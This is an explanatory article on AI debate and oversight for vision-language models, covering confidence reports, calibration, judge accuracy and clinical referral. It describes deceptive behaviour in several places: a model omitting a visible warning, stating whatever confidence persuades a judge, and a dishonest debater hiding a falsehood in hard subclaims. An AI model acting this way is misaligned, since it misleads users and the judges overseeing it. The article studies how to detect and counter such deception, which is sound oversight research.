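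Such mistakes could also spread through training. Fine-tuning LLaVA-OneVision on the judge's written reasoning from the debates raised its average accuracy on benchmarks left out of training from 63.2% to 67.5%. But the same procedure would also teach a model any false descriptions the judge had accepted.

### Lies and honest mistakes

Suppose two models are shown a photograph of a medicine bottle with a warning label. One reads the label but leaves the warning out of its answer. The other can't make out the label and reports with 95% confidence that there is no warning. Both answers leave the user unaware of the warning, but only the first model is deceptive.

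*Debate with Images* (2026), presented at the machine-learning conference ICML, is about deception. Its test set, MM-DeceptionBench, contains situations in which a model may hide an important visual fact, exaggerate what it can see, or invent details. Several AI agents then argue opposing sides of each case and must support their claims with concrete visual evidence. The debate is meant to expose misleading answers that a single AI judge might miss.

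Requiring evidence from the image should also help with honest mistakes, but only if another agent can see what the first agent missed. Two copies of a model will often misread a label in the same way, so they won't disagree about it.

Tests of confidence offer little protection against deception. A deceptive model can state whatever confidence is most likely to persuade the judge, even if it can accurately estimate its own reliability. The calculations below therefore assume honest debaters.

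### What is a confidence report worth?

Suppose two debaters disagree and exactly one is right. Each says "confident" or "not confident", and the judge has no other information. The judge should follow the more confident debater and toss a coin if their reports match. People often do something similar, which *Does interaction matter?* calls the "confidence heuristic".

Let the debaters say "confident" on 82% of their right answers and 66% of their wrong ones, as the two observers in the earlier signal detection example did. There are four possible combinations:

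| Right debater | Wrong debater | How often | Judge is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confident | Not confident | 0.82 × 0.34 = 27.9% | Always |
| Confident | Confident | 0.82 × 0.66 = 54.1% | Half the time |
| Not confident | Not confident | 0.18 × 0.34 = 6.1% | Half the time |
| Not confident | Confident | 0.18 × 0.66 = 11.9% | Never |

The judge is right in 58% of all debates, in 27.9% because of the reports and in 30.1% by luck. In 60% of debates, the reports match, so the judge learns nothing from them.

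By the same calculation, the judge would be right 70% of the time if the debaters said "confident" on only 42% of their wrong answers, and 50% of the time if they said it on every answer.

With h as the share of right answers given with confidence, and f as the share of wrong ones, the four rows reduce to:

judge's accuracy = ½ × (1 + h − f)

This is also the type-2 AUROC for a two-level scale, with ties counting as half.

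Published AUROCs will often overstate how much a judge can learn, though, because mixing easy and hard questions inflates them. Noticing which questions are hard doesn't help a judge when both debaters are answering the same question.

### When debaters share a blind spot

Multiplying the rates in the table assumes that the two reports are independent given who is right, meaning that once we know which debater is right, knowing one report doesn't help us predict the other. This assumption could easily be false for models with similar training looking at the same murky photograph.

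Suppose the right debater is confident whenever the wrong one is. Their reports then differ in only 16% of debates, instead of 40%, but the judge is always right when they differ. The judge's overall accuracy is still 58%, because the formula depends only on the difference between h and f.

The greater danger is that a shared blind spot changes h and f. With the four-eared rabbit, a debater that reports the usual two ears may be confident, while one that noticed the extra ears may be less confident. If debaters were confident in 60% of right answers (h) and 80% of wrong ones (f), a judge who followed confidence would be right only 40% of the time, which is worse than tossing a coin.

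If both debaters report two ears, the judge has no disagreement to resolve. This could happen often, because the models' most common mistake on such images is to report the usual count.

### Two people and a faint pattern

People can gain a lot by sharing their confidence. In *Optimally interacting minds*, Bahrami, Olsen and colleagues (2010) showed pairs of people two brief displays of six striped patches. One patch in one of the displays had slightly higher contrast, and each person had to say which display it was in. If they disagreed, they talked it over and gave a joint answer.

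The researchers measured sensitivity, s, by how steeply accuracy rose with contrast. They compared several theories of what the partners tell each other. If they share only their confidence, the pair's best possible sensitivity is:

s(pair) = (s₁ + s₂) / √2

If they could also share how reliable their view was, as a separate piece of information, it would be √(s₁² + s₂²). Here is what the two theories predict when the better partner has a sensitivity of 1:

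| Weaker partner | Pair, sharing confidence | Pair, also sharing reliability |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.41 | 1.41 |
| 0.5 | 1.06 | 1.12 |
| 0.2 | 0.85 | 1.02 |

Two partners who share only their confidence do worse together than the better partner does alone if the weaker partner's sensitivity is less than about 41% of the better partner's.

The results fitted this theory. Partners with similar sensitivity did better together than the better one did alone. The researchers then secretly added visual noise to one person's display, and the benefit disappeared. When the partners' sensitivities differed most, the pair usually did worse than its better member.

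*What failure in collective decision-making tells us about metacognition* (Bahrami, Olsen and colleagues, 2012) explains this loss with the example of two cricket umpires who disagree about whether a bowler's foot crossed the line. An umpire's confidence combines how far over the line the foot seemed to be with how clearly he saw it. His colleague hears only the combined result, so he can't tell a clear view of a close call from a blurry view of an obvious one.

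A judge comparing two VLMs has the same problem. Adhikari and Lapata found something similar when one debater was much stronger than the other. On MME, for example, debates between Qwen2.5-VL and Molmo-7B-O made the results worse.

The 2010 study also tested which kinds of communication the pairs needed. Partners gained nothing when they could share only their choices, even though they learned the correct answer after every trial. They still gained when they could talk but never learned the correct answer. This is encouraging for a judge who doesn't know the correct answer, but only if the debaters' confidence is as informative as people's. Several small VLMs stayed about 90% confident in thick fog, so a judge would learn little from comparing the confidence of two such models.

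### Both sides expect to win

Arguing can make a model's confidence less informative. In *When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win*, Prasad and Nguyen (2025) ran 60 debates on policy questions among ten text models, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet and o3-mini. After each of three speeches, the models privately estimated their chance of winning.

Since only one side wins each debate, the two sides' estimates of their own chances of winning should average 50%. They averaged 72.9% after the opening speeches and 83.3% at the end. In 61.7% of debates, both sides finished with an estimate of at least 75%.

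The averages are the more convincing evidence. In a single debate, both sides could reasonably be optimistic, because each debater made its estimates before seeing its opponent's latest speech and so had slightly different information. Over many debates, the average would still have to be 50%.

When models debated copies of themselves, their average confidence in winning rose from 64.1% to 75.2%. Telling them that their chance of winning was exactly 50% helped, but their confidence still rose from 50% to 57.1%.

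Winning a policy debate is different from being right about a picture, and these models are now old. But if visual debaters also become more confident as they argue, both will end up saying "confident", and the judge will again have to guess which one is right. Recording each model's confidence before it knows that anyone disagrees would be safer.

*How trait confidence and communication shape dyadic decision outcomes and confidence matching* (2026) reports that human partners' confidence ratings also tend to drift towards each other over repeated trials. A difference between two partners' ratings may therefore become less informative the longer they work together.

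### Making probabilities part of the debate

In a debate that breaks a large question into smaller ones, a dishonest debater can break an easy question into parts so difficult that nobody can find the false one, even if everyone knows there is one. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) aims to prevent this with a debate in which one side has to give probabilities and the other side can challenge them.

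In one version of debate, a prover, Alice, breaks her claim into smaller claims. An estimator, Bob, gives each one a probability. Alice then picks one of these probabilities and says whether it is too high or too low. The debate continues on that smaller claim until it reaches a question a person can answer.

Suppose the question is whether a car in a photograph is parked illegally. Alice says it is, because the sign bans parking, its arrow points right, and the car is to the right of the sign. Bob gives these claims probabilities of 95%, 60% and 90%. Alice thinks the arrow is clear and says 60% is too low, so they debate the arrow.

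If Alice has hidden a falsehood so well that neither side can find it, Bob can give her claims low probabilities. She loses because she can't reliably show that any of those probabilities is unreasonable. The researchers prove that an honest Bob can win on average against a dishonest Alice using a comparable amount of computation.

An honest Alice can also win, but her argument has to be stable, meaning small changes in the probabilities don't overturn the conclusion. The July 2026 version of the paper corrects an error in an earlier version's definition of stability that had affected the main theorem.

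Bob's probabilities only need to be good enough that Alice can't find a consistent error in them. If he is overconfident about foggy pictures and she can tell, she can win by saying that his numbers are too high. But if neither of them notices the fog, his mistake goes uncorrected.

The method also needs a judge who can answer the smallest questions. A blind judge can't say which way an arrow points, so someone would have to look at that part of the photograph. The paper's results are theorems, so they don't show whether current VLMs can give probabilities this good.

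### Is confidence a measurement or testimony?

Calibration treats a stated confidence of 95% like a reading from an instrument. *Uncertainty as Perceptual Testimony in Vision-Language Models* (2026), another ICML paper, argues that this is a category error. It says that "I'm 95% sure" is testimony from a witness, and that we should ask of it what we ask of a witness:

- **Does it respond to counter-evidence?** Confidence should fall when the model learns that part of the object is hidden. It shouldn't fall just because someone asks "Are you sure?"
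- **Does it fit the reasons given?** A model that calls the edges blurry shouldn't be as sure as one that calls them sharp.
- **Do the words fit the image?** What the model says should agree with what the image shows.

The paper illustrates this with 30 image-classification questions for Claude Sonnet 4.6, using noise, occlusion, challenges in the text and pressure that offered no evidence. The model gave specific visual reasons, but its confidence stayed near the maximum under mild image damage, even as the evidence it cited got weaker.

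That test is small, and high confidence under *mild* damage may be justified. Light fog, for example, hardly reduced the accuracy of small models. A blind judge also can't use the third question, because that requires comparing the words with the image.

The strongest argument for the testimony view is that a record of past accuracy applies only to similar conditions. A model can be well calibrated on clear photographs and badly overconfident on dark ones. If its confidence responds to signs that its perception is unreliable, a judge has more reason to trust it on a new kind of image. Yang and colleagues tested a similar property, which VL-Calibration did not improve.

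But a judge still needs to know how often similar testimony has turned out to be true. A stranger's good reasons don't provide that record, and language models are good at producing plausible reasons.

The earlier example shows how much an observer's accuracy record can help a judge. One observer is right 84% of the time and the other 69%, but their confidence reports are equally informative. If the task has two choices and the observers make mistakes independently, a judge who knows only their accuracy records can side with the better observer and be right in 70% of their disagreements, compared with 58% for a judge who knows only their confidence.

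Knowing both hardly helps in this example, because even when the better observer is unsure and the weaker one is confident, they are about equally likely to be right.

### Checking instead of trusting

In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) found that debate works when the judge checks claims. One model proposed a solution to a programming or logic problem, another criticised it, and a weaker model that could see the whole problem judged whether the solution was correct.

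The critic helped in three of five combinations of models, raising the judge's score by 7 to 16 points over what it got when it heard only the proposer. In these three, the critic was better than the judge at spotting wrong solutions, and the judge treated the criticism as something to verify. In the other two, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge tended to treat the criticism as testimony. Five combinations are too few to establish a general rule, but a blind judge would struggle to verify criticism because it can't check any claim about what the picture shows.

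Human judges may benefit more from debate than AI judges do. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) studied text debates about little-known scientific and technological topics, with Claude Opus 4.5 arguing both sides. Debate raised human judges' accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, while a single adviser didn't help. Among AI judges, GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 84.8% to 90.4%, and Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, a drop just short of statistical significance.

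Even after the debate, the human judges did only moderately better than chance at choosing between two statements. They could also draw on general knowledge, which helps much less in judging what a particular photograph shows.

### Four ways to help the judge

| Remedy | What it can expose | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-examination | An account that contradicts itself | A mistake described consistently |
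| A cropped piece of the image | A claim that the crop contradicts | Whatever lies outside the crop, or is lost in the fog |
| Answer probability | Doubt that the model doesn't put into words | Errors made with high probability |
| Independent check of image quality | Fog, blur, low resolution | A clear image that the model misreads |

**Cross-examination** has shown little benefit so far. In preliminary tests, Elasky and colleagues found no significant benefit from letting the judge ask questions, and Kenton and colleagues left it out because earlier work had found no benefit. In the blind-judge study, the judge questioned single advisers, but they still persuaded it too often. Questioning the model in a new conversation, without its earlier answers, might work better because the model couldn't just repeat its first account.

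Cropped images are the closest equivalent to verified quotations in text debates. A program should cut the crop from the original file at full resolution, so that the judge sees the real image and not a model's description of it. The opponent should also be able to submit a crop, because a debater could leave out the part of the image that disproves its claim. The judge must be able to see at least the crop, which may be enough to settle a simple dispute about a sign or a label.

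The probability a model assigns to its answer is usually a better guide than the confidence it states, as Ferdous found. But a judge can't directly compare the probabilities of two different models, because answers given 90% may almost always be right for one model and be right much less often for the other. The judge would first need each model's record on similar images. Users of commercial models often can't see the probabilities.

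A judge can use an image-quality check to decide whether a debate is worth holding, but not which debater is right, since both have the same image. If the number plate is 3 pixels tall, the right verdict is that nobody can read it, however well the debaters argue.

A related check tests whether the answer depends on the image. *Detecting Unreliable Responses in Generative Vision-Language Models via Visual Uncertainty* (2025) describes removing the visual evidence relevant to the question and measuring how much the model's output changes. If a debater still reads the same number from a plate that someone has painted over, the number didn't come from the plate. A large change is less informative, because a model can use the right part of the image and still misread it.

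### When the model decides who gets a second look

Using a VLM in a debate is less common than having it handle cases alone and refer the ones it is unsure about to a person. A clinic might do this with scans. *Uncertainty Is Not a Safety Net for Clinical VQA* (Fazla, Testoni and colleagues, 2026) starts from the premise that safe clinical use requires reliable estimates of a model's uncertainty.

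In a debate, the judge benefits from the difference between h and f. In this arrangement, f alone is the share of errors that nobody checks. If a model says "confident" on 66% of its wrong answers, nobody checks those errors, and lowering the share to 42% would still leave 42% unchecked. The model's expressions of doubt catch no errors in cases where it doesn't realise that it can't see.

The same remedies can reduce this risk:

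1. **Check the image first.** Send poor images to a person without asking the model how sure it is.
2. **Let the model decline.** A suitable option to abstain can reveal doubt that its stated confidence hides.
3. **Set any probability cut-off on damaged images as well as clear ones.** Otherwise it may be too lenient in fog.
4. **Ask a second, different model.** A disagreement is a reason for review even if both models are confident, though it won't reveal mistakes that they share.
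5. **Show the reviewer the image.** A radiologist who reads only the model's description is a blind judge, and may approve a fluent account of something that isn't there.

The clinic should also have someone check a random sample of the confident answers. If people review only the doubtful cases, they won't find out how often the model is confidently wrong. The sample has to be fairly large. If a reviewer checks 100 confident answers and finds no errors, the true error rate could still be about 3%, or 300 unnoticed errors in every 10,000 confident answers.
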